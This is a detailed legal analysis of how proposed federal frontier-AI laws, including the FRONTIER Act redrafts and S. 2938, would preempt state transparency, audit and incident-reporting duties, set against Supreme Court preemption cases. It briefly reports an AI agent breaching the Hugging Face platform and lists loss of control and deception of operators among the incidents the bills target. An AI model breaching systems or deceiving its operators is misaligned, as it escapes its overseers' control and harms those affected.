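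Without such a shield, few firms would want this work, since one missed warning could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But the shield also removes a reason for IVOs to be careful. In *Bates* the Court stressed that the threat of lawsuits encourages makers of dangerous products to use the utmost care. The main replacement here is the threat of losing a license, which would not compensate anyone. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail to meet the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

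The immunity does not cover the developer or a compliance auditor that has no IVO license, so a hospital could still bring a state claim against either.

### The gap before federal duties begin

When the sponsors introduced the bill, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the private market for overseeing companies "will take years to set up", while the preemption of state laws would be immediate. He is right about preemption, because Section 9 has no delayed start. The federal duties would begin at different times.

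| Duty | When the federal version begins | Which states already require it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | On enactment | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Incident report | When the Under Secretary opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Published framework | One year after enactment | California now; New York from January 2027; Illinois from January 2028 |
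| Yearly compliance audit | One year after enactment | Illinois from January 2028 |
| IVO assessment | Up to one year after the first IVO able to take on the work gets its license | None |

The gap is most serious for frameworks. A developer could abandon its California framework on the day the bill became law and owe no federal one for a year. Routine incident reports would also lapse until the Under Secretary opened the reporting channel, although the duty to alert law enforcement within 24 hours would apply immediately. Commerce missed its deadline for listing "onerous" state laws by months, so the 180-day deadline may be optimistic.

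Audits, which Carson emphasized, are a weaker example. If Congress had enacted the bill in December 2026, large developers would have had to hire compliance auditors by December 2027, shortly before Illinois's duty begins. Those auditors need no license, so the deadline would hold even if Commerce wrote no rules. The IVO assessments would take longer. Even if Commerce met its deadline and licensed an IVO the same day, very large developers could wait until mid-2028 to hire one. If Commerce never licensed any, the duty would never begin. That would be a failure of the federal regime, but the states would not lose an existing requirement, because none of them currently requires such assessments.

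Supporters could reply that developers have already published frameworks and have little reason to withdraw them. That may be true of the best-known companies, but it would depend on their goodwill for the year in which no government could compel them. The gap would also disappear if "new" were read to leave existing state laws in force. A simpler solution would be to end each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

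### No end date, and the reach of the incident clause

Carson also objects that the bill's preemption has no sunset and so would restrict the states permanently. The June draft's three-year limit would have ended the federal office's authority along with the bar on state laws. Without that limit, the office would keep its authority, but section 9 would continue to apply even if the office did nothing, and the states could regain their powers only through another act of Congress.

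ARI's third concern is that a clause intended for catastrophic risk could displace state laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording on incident reports gives this concern some basis, because the definitions of transparency and auditing refer to catastrophic risk but the phrase "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" does not. For example, a state might require developers of diagnostic software to report serious misdiagnoses to its health department. Section 9 could displace that law, because the law targets AI developers and a misdiagnosis is arguably a safety incident involving an AI model.

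The provision can reasonably be read to cover only incidents that bear on catastrophic harm. Its heading is "Frontier AI incident reporting", and most of its examples, such as stolen weights and loss of control, are typical frontier risks. It then covers "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the listed incidents should too. The state could also require the hospital, as the user of the software, to make the report. A court might accept the narrow reading, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a reference to catastrophic risk.

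ARI notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the act. Members of the public, and presumably employees, could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but that channel does not cover a company's failure to follow its framework. The bill also does not protect employees from retaliation. California's whistleblower protection should survive because section 9 covers disclosure and reporting "by a developer", and an employee's complaint does not come from the developer.

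### The case for a single standard

Supporters argue that overlapping rules would waste effort. King warns that state laws could create duplicate reports or, worse, contradictory requirements that force companies to build different products for different states. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

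The point about duplication is fair, because a large developer will soon have to send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to three states, and ownership filings to two. Contradictions between the three laws are harder to find, since they share their main definitions and a company can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest deadline and publishing one sufficiently detailed framework. Congress could reduce duplication by having one office receive and share each report, without removing any state's power to ask for more.

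The better argument is that the bill would protect the public more than the states have. No state licenses auditors to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, and none can stop a dangerous model in an emergency. The bill also matches New York's reporting deadline, requires audits nationwide and allows much larger penalties than any state does. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft, according to King. States would lose little in substance if the Under Secretary did the job well. They would mainly lose the ability to respond if the Under Secretary did it badly, and to act first on new dangers.

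Some sponsors also defend the bill as the best that could pass. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said Congress needed a bill that could become law, even an imperfect one. That argument justifies preemption only if the federal duties could not pass without it. King notes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states had opposed the June draft's preemption provision, so the clause was also driving away support. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

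## The November 2026 redraft: a federal minimum that states may exceed

By early December 2026, no hearing or vote on the FRONTIER Act had been reported. Representative Subramanyam had pushed in August for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), he also wanted new language on containing models, because an agent built on OpenAI models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, up from five at its introduction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then Trahan was rewriting the bill's clause on state law.

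On November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, she released a section-by-section description of a new version. The July bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three subject areas. The new version would keep state laws that are more protective than the bill and override weaker ones, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

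Lau and colleagues summarize two other changes that Politico reported. Trahan would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies that let AI systems do most of the work of building new models, a practice known as recursive self-improvement. The three state frontier laws cover that practice only indirectly, through their rules on the risks of using models internally. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

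### Which state duties would fall

Trahan had not released the bill's text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the two accounts of it differ slightly. Politico's account is that the bill would override "less stringent" state laws, while Trahan's is that "more protective" ones would survive. A state duty exactly equal to the federal one would survive under Politico's wording but might not under Trahan's. New York's requirement to report incidents within 72 hours would be such a duty if the redraft kept the July bill's deadline. Stringency and protectiveness also differ, since a rule can burden a company without protecting anyone.

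A federal minimum can work without displacing weaker state laws. A developer that reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours can also report to California within 15 days. Ending California's requirement would spare the developer a second filing, but the state attorney general could no longer seek a state penalty for a missed report and would have to rely on the federal act. In the July version of that act, states can sue only after opting in through regulations that the Under Secretary has no deadline to write.

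The redraft could also repeat the July bill's gap, in which state duties end before the matching federal duties begin, unless it required courts to compare state duties only with federal duties already in force.

Utah's HB 286, which the White House called unfixable, shows how a federal minimum would affect some parts of a state law differently from others. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a state senate seat and plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the first version, which would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and let employees who disclosed problems sue over retaliation. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

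A 72-hour federal deadline would probably preempt the 15-day incident report. The child protection plan should stand in any case, because even the July bill exempted state rules that protect minors. The whistleblower provision would also have a good chance of surviving, unless Trahan adds a stronger federal one. Fiefia could keep his incident report by shortening its deadline, which the July bill would not have allowed.

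### Ranking duties that differ in kind

A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but duties of different kinds are harder to rank. The federal health-privacy rule issued under HIPAA has a detailed method for ranking them. A court applying that rule first asks whether the state law is "contrary" to the federal one, meaning that a hospital or insurer could not obey both, or that the state law is an obstacle to the federal act's purposes. If it is not contrary, both laws apply and there is no need to rank them.

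A contrary state law generally survives only if it is "more stringent". Section 160.202 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines that phrase with six criteria, and a state law needs to meet only one:

- it restricts a use or disclosure of health records that the federal rule would permit, other than disclosure to the patient or to federal investigators;
- it gives patients greater rights to see or amend their records;
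- it gives patients more information about how others use their records and about their rights;
- it tightens the conditions for a patient's permission, for example by narrowing its scope or duration;
- it requires more detailed records or reports of disclosures, or requires a hospital to keep them longer;
- on any other matter, it gives the patient greater privacy protection.

The criteria compare laws subject by subject, so a state law can be weak on record-keeping and still survive on patient access. They also all serve the patient, so it is fairly clear which direction counts as "more," even though some favor secrecy and others disclosure. But an AI incident report serves at least two groups. Officials need it quickly to respond, and the public wants to read it to judge the company.

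A federal act might require a developer to report stolen model weights confidentially to the Under Secretary within 24 hours, while a state requires the developer to publish an account within 15 days. The last column of the table covers the reverse case, in which the federal duty is public and the state duty is confidential.

| How a court compares them | State duty: public, 15 days | State duty: confidential, 24 hours |
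|---|---|---|
| By speed alone | Falls | Survives |
| By public access alone | Survives | Falls |
| Feature by feature, with one advantage enough | Survives | Survives |
| By asking first whether a developer can obey both | Survives, unless publication defeats a federal purpose | Survives |

If a court used speed or public access alone, the result would depend on which purpose the judge preferred, although a developer could file on the first day and publish on the fifteenth. The last two methods, which come from the health-privacy rule, avoid that choice. A developer's best argument against the state would then be the obstacle test. If Congress made federal reports confidential only to stop officials from releasing them, the company could publish without obstructing that purpose. But if Congress wanted to keep attackers from learning about a weakness before the company had repaired it, publishing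 an account on day 15 could defeat that purpose. The state would have a much better case if its law let the company remove security details, as all three state laws do for the documents they now require developers to publish.

The example is hypothetical, because the three states keep incident reports confidential. But the laws already differ in a similar way on which companies must publish a framework. California's revenue test and the July bill's test of revenue and AI spending each cover some companies that the other omits, so neither law is stricter overall. A court that compared them company by company would keep California's duty for any company that the federal act left out.

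Audits and model evaluations would be the hardest to rank, because there is no agreed measure of their quality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Without those methods, a court could compare little about federal and state audits except how often they take place and who sees the results.

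Trahan could avoid much of this litigation by defining "more protective" in the text, with a list of criteria suited to AI. A state duty might qualify if it had an earlier deadline, covered more events or companies, required more detail, or reached a wider audience. Like the health-privacy criteria, such a list would heavily favor the states, because most new state laws would exceed the federal one in at least one respect.

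### Other proposals for a floor

On the day Trahan released her summary, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a separate House bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling, empowering states to adopt stronger protections for their communities" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

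Maloy's support shows that a federal minimum is not only a Democratic position. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", nine months after the White House helped defeat Utah's attempt to do so. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the text. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses the same short title for a different proposal, under which a federal standards agency would lead AI model testing.

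Ted Lieu, a California Democrat whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, which would set a federal minimum. His position has hardened somewhat since December 2025, when he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". On November 9, 2026, he said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reported, citing Bloomberg Government.

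Not every advocate of strong federal rules had insisted that states be free to exceed them. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected to the June draft's preemption clause. It backed the July bill after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules cover, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

### Whether the strictest state would set the rules for everyone

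Industry groups object that a federal minimum would leave developers subject to several regimes at once. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this case at a panel in Washington on December 1. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, adding that he wants "a harmonized national approach" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently, and that some companies might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

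Opponents also object that a federal minimum would still let large states set national policy. A developer usually trains one model and publishes one framework for the whole country, so if a large state requires more, the company will probably change its practice everywhere, including in states whose legislatures rejected the same rule. It could leave the large state, but doing so would be expensive. Illinois, for example, could in effect require every large developer selling there to hire an annual auditor for its whole safety program. Opponents can fairly argue that such decisions belong to Congress, where every state has a vote.

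Supporters of a federal minimum reply that the duties mostly overlap, because the state laws and the federal bills follow the same template. Apart from the Illinois audit, they differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports. Companies already report toxic releases under this kind of arrangement, with federal law setting a minimum and states free to require more.

Schruers's examples do not seriously weaken this reply. He pointed to state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they come from online safety laws, and no comparable conflict has appeared among the frontier laws. CCIA's cost estimate is also too broad to help. Its chief economist calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through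 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it does not isolate the cost of the frontier laws.

Alan Butler of EPIC, the civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A strong enough federal law would then serve as a common standard, and courts could resolve direct contradictions through ordinary conflict preemption. If Congress matched them on every point, a federal floor and a federal ceiling would have the same effect on the day of enactment. The July bill came fairly close by adopting New York's deadline and requiring audits nationwide, so most of the remaining dispute is about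 laws that states have not yet written.

The reply that state laws overlap is weaker for those future laws. The current laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois chose to copy California, and later legislatures may not. New York's new office can also add requirements by rule. Defenders of a federal minimum have to argue that states' freedom to set different rules is worth its drawbacks, as Fiefia did when he called states "laboratories of democracy". He said of the June draft's three-year bar on state rules, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. That division is closer to the July bill than to a federal minimum, and it is in tension with his plan to reintroduce a frontier bill in Utah.

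Displacing state law also would not guarantee developers a single set of rules, because Congress is considering overlapping federal requirements. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If both became law, a company could have to file two federal reports on the same event even if no state required one.

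### What the developers have said

Most of the developers' public statements, such as the 2025 complaints from Meta, OpenAI and Google, predate the redraft and concern state laws in general. OpenAI had published its blueprint for a federal framework by June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three would accept a federal minimum that states may exceed.

Anthropic published its "Advanced AI Framework" in June 2026 and later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), dated November 5, describes the draft as early and private. Under the draft, developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly.

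The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three subjects as the July bill's section 9. It is therefore closer to the July ceiling than to Trahan's redraft, though how much state law would survive depends on wording that Baker Botts does not quote. The draft's emergency power is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. The commerce secretary would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model instead of suspending it by order, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

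The trade group CCIA has put harmonization first but has not publicly rejected a floor. Before the December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked whether CCIA would accept one, or whether a floor would leave industry with the existing patchwork. Schruers's remarks at the panel did not settle the question. A floor that copied the strictest existing state rules might give companies most of the uniformity they want for a few years, but with no assurance that it would last.

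### A new Congress in January

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses, including every version of the FRONTIER Act. A sponsor in the 120th Congress would have to reintroduce it, recruit cosponsors again and start over in committee. In that Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to Lau and colleagues.

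In the House, the change strongly favors a federal minimum that states may exceed. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, and Lieu will be one of their leaders. Trahan could pass her version there without Obernolte. His July clause could advance only if Democratic leaders brought forward a standard that states may not exceed, which one of them has publicly rejected. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will also join the House. He has proposed federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and fines.

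The Senate and the president are larger obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. Trump has not publicly threatened to veto Trahan's redraft, but in March the White House asked Congress to displace state rules on AI development, which is close to the opposite of what she proposes. Obernolte's support could therefore matter more in 2027 than the House margin suggests, because it could show Republican senators and the White House that the bill is not partisan.

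It is also unclear which bill Democrats will choose. Trahan, Lieu and the Jacobs group each have a proposal for a federal minimum, and other members want to go well beyond disclosure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

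The election is weak evidence of how voters view preemption. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two issues. The more than 40 AI-related ballot measures that voters approved concerned data centers.

If Congress and the president cannot agree, regulation of frontier AI will be left to the states. New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's law take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further frontier AI laws more likely. Each new law would strengthen the companies' case for a national standard, but it would also give Democrats in Congress less reason to accept a ban on stricter state laws in exchange for one.

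## A federal disclosure law that says nothing about the states

If members of Congress cannot agree whether a federal disclosure law should set a minimum standard or replace state laws, they could pass one that does not mention state law. Judges would then decide which state duties survive by asking whether each one conflicts with the federal act. One such bill, S. 2938, has been pending since Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. A year later, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that his chamber would not act on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day. Unless Congress passes S. 2938 first, it will lapse on January 3 along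 with the FRONTIER Act.

### What S. 2938 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) contains neither a preemption clause nor a savings clause. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and provide the materials it requests, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a system without meeting these duties, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

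The department would test how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, deception of the system's operators and threats to critical infrastructure. It would give each developer a report on the results and send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill therefore has little in common with the state frontier laws. The Energy Department could see far more of a model than any state office can, but the bill would not require developers to publish a framework or a transparency report, or to report incidents to anyone. California, New York and Illinois would continue to impose those duties. If the department missed its 90-day deadline for setting up the program, California's attorney general could still sue a developer that had no published framework. Under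 the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the state duty might already have ended by then.

A bill can also address state law in one part and not in another. Senator Marsha Blackburn's longer AI draft, on the U.S. Senate's website, has a title with the same section headings as the core of S. 2938, and its part on children's online safety has a separate section on state laws. If Congress enacted the testing program in a package like that, judges would interpret the program's silence on state law in light of the clauses elsewhere in the package.

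### When a company cannot obey both laws

Judges have traditionally been slow to find impossibility preemption, which applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law. The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963), which concerned a 1925 California law that banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil by weight. Federal marketing orders set maturity standards for Florida avocados based on picking date, size and weight, but not oil content. Some Florida avocados could therefore meet the federal standard and fail California's.

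The Court did not find it impossible to comply with both laws, because nothing in the record showed that growers could not leave the fruit on the tree until it had enough oil. Federal law set the earliest day they could pick it, and California in effect made them wait longer. The Court also rejected the growers' argument that a federal certificate should protect them from stricter state rules, although it added that no state may completely exclude commerce that the federal government has licensed.

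An AI developer would get the same answer if it claimed that taking part in the Energy Department's tests excused it from publishing a framework in California. Its claim would be weaker than the growers', because S. 2938 requires developers to take part in the tests but sets no passing score, and the department would not certify the model as safe.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) made impossibility easier to prove. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder, after taking a generic digestive drug for several years. They sued the manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not strengthen it on their own. They could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to seek a change to both labels, but had not.

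The women argued that the manufacturers could not plead impossibility without having tried. The Court called this "a fair argument" but rejected it, 5–4. It asked only whether a company could "independently" do under federal law what state law required, and a company cannot if it needs the federal government's special permission, which depends on an agency's judgment. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had allowed a similar claim against a brand-name manufacturer because federal rules let that company strengthen its warning without waiting for approval.

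*PLIVA* matters here because the federal statute on generic drugs had neither a preemption clause nor a savings clause. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the absence of an express preemption clause was not a reason to rule out a conflict. A state cannot avoid a real conflict by arguing that the company could leave the market. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*, the Court reversed a lower court that had accepted that argument about another generic drug.

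S. 2938 could make it impossible for a developer to comply with both federal and state law in one situation. The Energy Department's tests would be classified, while the state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. If a classified test showed that a developer's model could help build a nerve agent, the developer could not lawfully publish that result unless the government allowed it, and under *PLIVA* it would not have to ask for permission. The state laws mostly avoid this conflict because they let developers redact published documents to protect national security. If a future state law lacked that exception, federal law would displace its requirement to publish classified results, but the developer would still have to publish the rest.

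### When a state law obstructs a federal purpose

A company that can obey both laws may still argue that the state law is an obstacle to the "full purposes and objectives of Congress", a phrase the Supreme Court first used in 1941. Developers would probably rely on this argument more than on impossibility, because two disclosure duties are usually easy to combine. Two car-safety cases show how much the outcome can depend on the reason behind a federal rule.

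Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda had been negligent to sell it that way. For that model year, a federal standard required automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic belts, in only some cars and let manufacturers choose the type. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court ruled against her, 5–4, because a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual phase-in, so that it could learn which worked best, costs could fall and the public could get used to them.

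Thanh Williamson died in a crash while riding in the middle row of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her seat had only a lap belt, and federal rules let manufacturers install either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), all eight justices who took part let her family's claim proceed. The Department of Transportation had considered lap-and-shoulder belts safer but decided that requiring them in those seats would cost too much for the benefit. The Court found that preserving the manufacturer's choice was not a significant purpose of the rule. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote both opinions, reasoned that if such a cost judgment were enough to displace state law, every federal safety minimum would become a maximum.

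Suppose a federal act that didn't mention state law required developers to publish a safety framework but let them choose how to test their models, and a state then required one particular test. If Congress had left the choice open to spare companies the expense, the state requirement would resemble the shoulder-belt claim that the Supreme Court allowed in *Williamson*. If Congress wanted companies to try different methods because nobody yet knows which ones work, it would be closer to the airbag claim that the Court found preempted in *Geier*. The second reason is plausible for AI because some evaluation methods are still immature. Sponsors who defend flexibility as a way of learning could therefore give developers an argument against stricter state laws without meaning to.

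An obstacle claim is harder to win when the purpose does not appear in the statute. In *Wyeth*, a Vermont musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer argued that state juries should not second-guess labels the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed, 6–3, partly because Congress had known about state lawsuits over drugs for some 70 years and had never expressly preempted them for prescription drugs. The Court treated Congress's silence, given that knowledge, as strong evidence that it did not object to the lawsuits.

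*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) tested the same issue in a field that the federal government largely controls. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state's real motive was nuclear safety, which federal law reserves to a federal commission. The Court upheld the ban, 6–3. Congress had given the commission power over processing uranium but not over conventional mining on private land. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned judges against displacing state law based on purposes that Congress never enacted, but only two other justices joined his opinion. The other three justices in the majority relied on narrower grounds.

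A majority adopted some of that caution in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three unauthorized immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. They argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal immigration enforcement. The Court upheld the convictions 5–4, ruling that a conflict must come from the Constitution or a federal statute, not from the enforcement preferences of federal officials. Justices Clarence Thomas and Gorsuch would have abandoned obstacle preemption.

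These decisions help the states, but they do not show a general trend against preemption. Justice Thomas also wrote *PLIVA*, and a justice who distrusts arguments about federal purposes may still be willing to displace a state law that requires what federal law forbids.

Obstacle claims have also succeeded where a state law touched on foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them, but did not mention state law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law because stricter state sanctions undercut the president's ability to bargain. Though Congress was presumably aware of the state law, its silence counted less in Massachusetts's favor than it later did in Diana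 Levine's. A developer would cite *Crosby* if a federal AI act gave the president flexible powers over models that foreign adversaries might exploit. The comparison would be weak for a state law that only required a company to publish its own safety plan.

Under S. 2938 as written, a developer's best obstacle argument would be that Congress wanted to gather evidence before anyone regulated. The argument would rest on the statement of purposes, which says that the program should ensure that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". But that sentence concerns the information Congress needs for federal oversight, and no provision says that the states should wait. State reports on incidents would also give Congress more evidence.

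It would also matter little that Congress had considered reporting duties and left them out. The Court rejected a comparable argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case brought after a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. The Court held that this decision did not stop states from imposing their own rule, so her husband could still sue the engine's manufacturer under state law.

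### A confidential federal report and a public state one

S. 2938 does not require incident reports, so a hypothetical federal act is needed to show where federal and state disclosure duties could conflict. Suppose Congress requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and requires the department to keep the report confidential. The act does not mention state law. One state requires a confidential report to its own emergency office within 24 hours and a public account of the incident within 30 days.

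If a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has stolen a model's weights, it can obey both laws by reporting to the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and to the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. on Thursday, then publishing its account within the month. The federal deadline is the latest time the company may report, and no rule prevents it from telling another government earlier. The same reasoning applied in the avocado case, except that here the state requires the company to act sooner.

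The developer might argue that Congress chose 72 hours to give engineers time to contain a breach before writing to regulators. That argument alone would probably fail, because the deadline would look like an ordinary minimum, as in *Williamson*, unless the act showed that Congress meant to keep those first three days free of other demands. The developer's case would be stronger if the federal act barred early reports or required Commerce's approval before any other notice.

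Confidentiality is a much stronger ground for an obstacle claim because that purpose appears in the act itself, so the developer would not need to ask a judge to guess what Congress wanted. The strength of the claim would depend on whom the confidentiality clause binds and why it exists.

| Federal provision | Can the company publish its own account? | Likely result for the state's publication duty |
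|---|---|---|
| Commerce officials may not release reports | Yes | Probably survives |
| The same, and the act says it aims to keep security weaknesses from attackers until the company repairs them | Yes | At risk where publication would reveal an unrepaired weakness |
| Commerce may order a company to delay publication | Yes, until Commerce issues an order | Survives unless there is an order, and then pauses |
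| The company may not disclose an incident without Commerce's consent | No | Displaced |

In the first case, the developer is free to publish, but it could argue that Congress promised secrecy to get candid reports. If its lawyers know that a public account is due in 30 days, they may advise engineers to tell Commerce as little as possible. A judge might accept this argument if the federal reports were voluntary. It is weaker when they are mandatory, because a company that leaves out required facts breaks federal law.

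The state can weaken the argument further by requiring the company to publish the facts but not the federal report itself. A report written within 72 hours will contain guesses, some of them wrong, and a company might reasonably hesitate to include them if the public would later read them. A state law requiring the company to publish that report would therefore come much closer to undoing the federal promise of confidentiality. A separate account written several weeks later can explain what happened without revealing what the company first suspected.

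In the second case, the result would depend on the incident. If the thieves used a flaw that the company had since fixed, an account on day 30 would not help anyone repeat the theft. If the flaw were still open, or other developers used the same software, the state's duty would probably survive only with a redaction clause like those in the three state laws.

The third case resembles *Wyeth*. The FDA could have reversed a stronger warning after the manufacturer added it, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have. The developer likewise could not escape the state duty by saying that Commerce might have objected to publication. But once Commerce issued an order under its statutory power, obeying the state would mean breaking federal law, so the state duty would be suspended until the order expired.

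In the fourth case, the state would lose under *PLIVA*. The company could ask Commerce for consent and might get it, but it could not publish without it. The 24-hour report might fail for the same reason if the ban applied to disclosures to state officials. A drafter who wanted to protect state reporting would have to exempt those disclosures.

If a court found a state's publication requirement preempted as an obstacle to federal law, the 24-hour reporting requirement should still stand. In *PLIVA*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted *Crosby* for the principle that federal law displaces state law "to the extent of any conflict". But the reporting requirement would also fall if the state's own courts decided that the legislature would not have wanted one requirement without the other.

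### Lies told to the federal office

Suppose instead that the developer files on time but tells Commerce that nobody stole the weights. Someone later uses the stolen model in an attack, and a state attorney general wants to penalize the company for lying. The state would have to address *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001).

Buckman was a consulting firm that had helped a manufacturer obtain FDA clearance for orthopedic bone screws. Patients who said the screws had injured them sued the firm under state law. They claimed that it had misled the FDA about how doctors would use the screws, which would never have reached the market otherwise. All nine justices agreed that the claims could not proceed, and seven held that federal law impliedly preempted them.

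The Court reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is federal by nature, so the usual presumption in favor of state law did not apply. The FDA had its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and it needed discretion over when to use them. The Court added that companies afraid of state juries might send the agency large numbers of unnecessary documents. The patients' claims also existed only because federal law had required disclosures to the FDA.

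All of this would apply fairly well to a false report to Commerce and slightly less well to S. 2938, whose minimum fine of $1 million a day gives officials less freedom to choose a light penalty than the FDA had. But federal officials would still decide whether to bring a case, and a court would probably bar a state from suing over a lie told only to the Energy Department.

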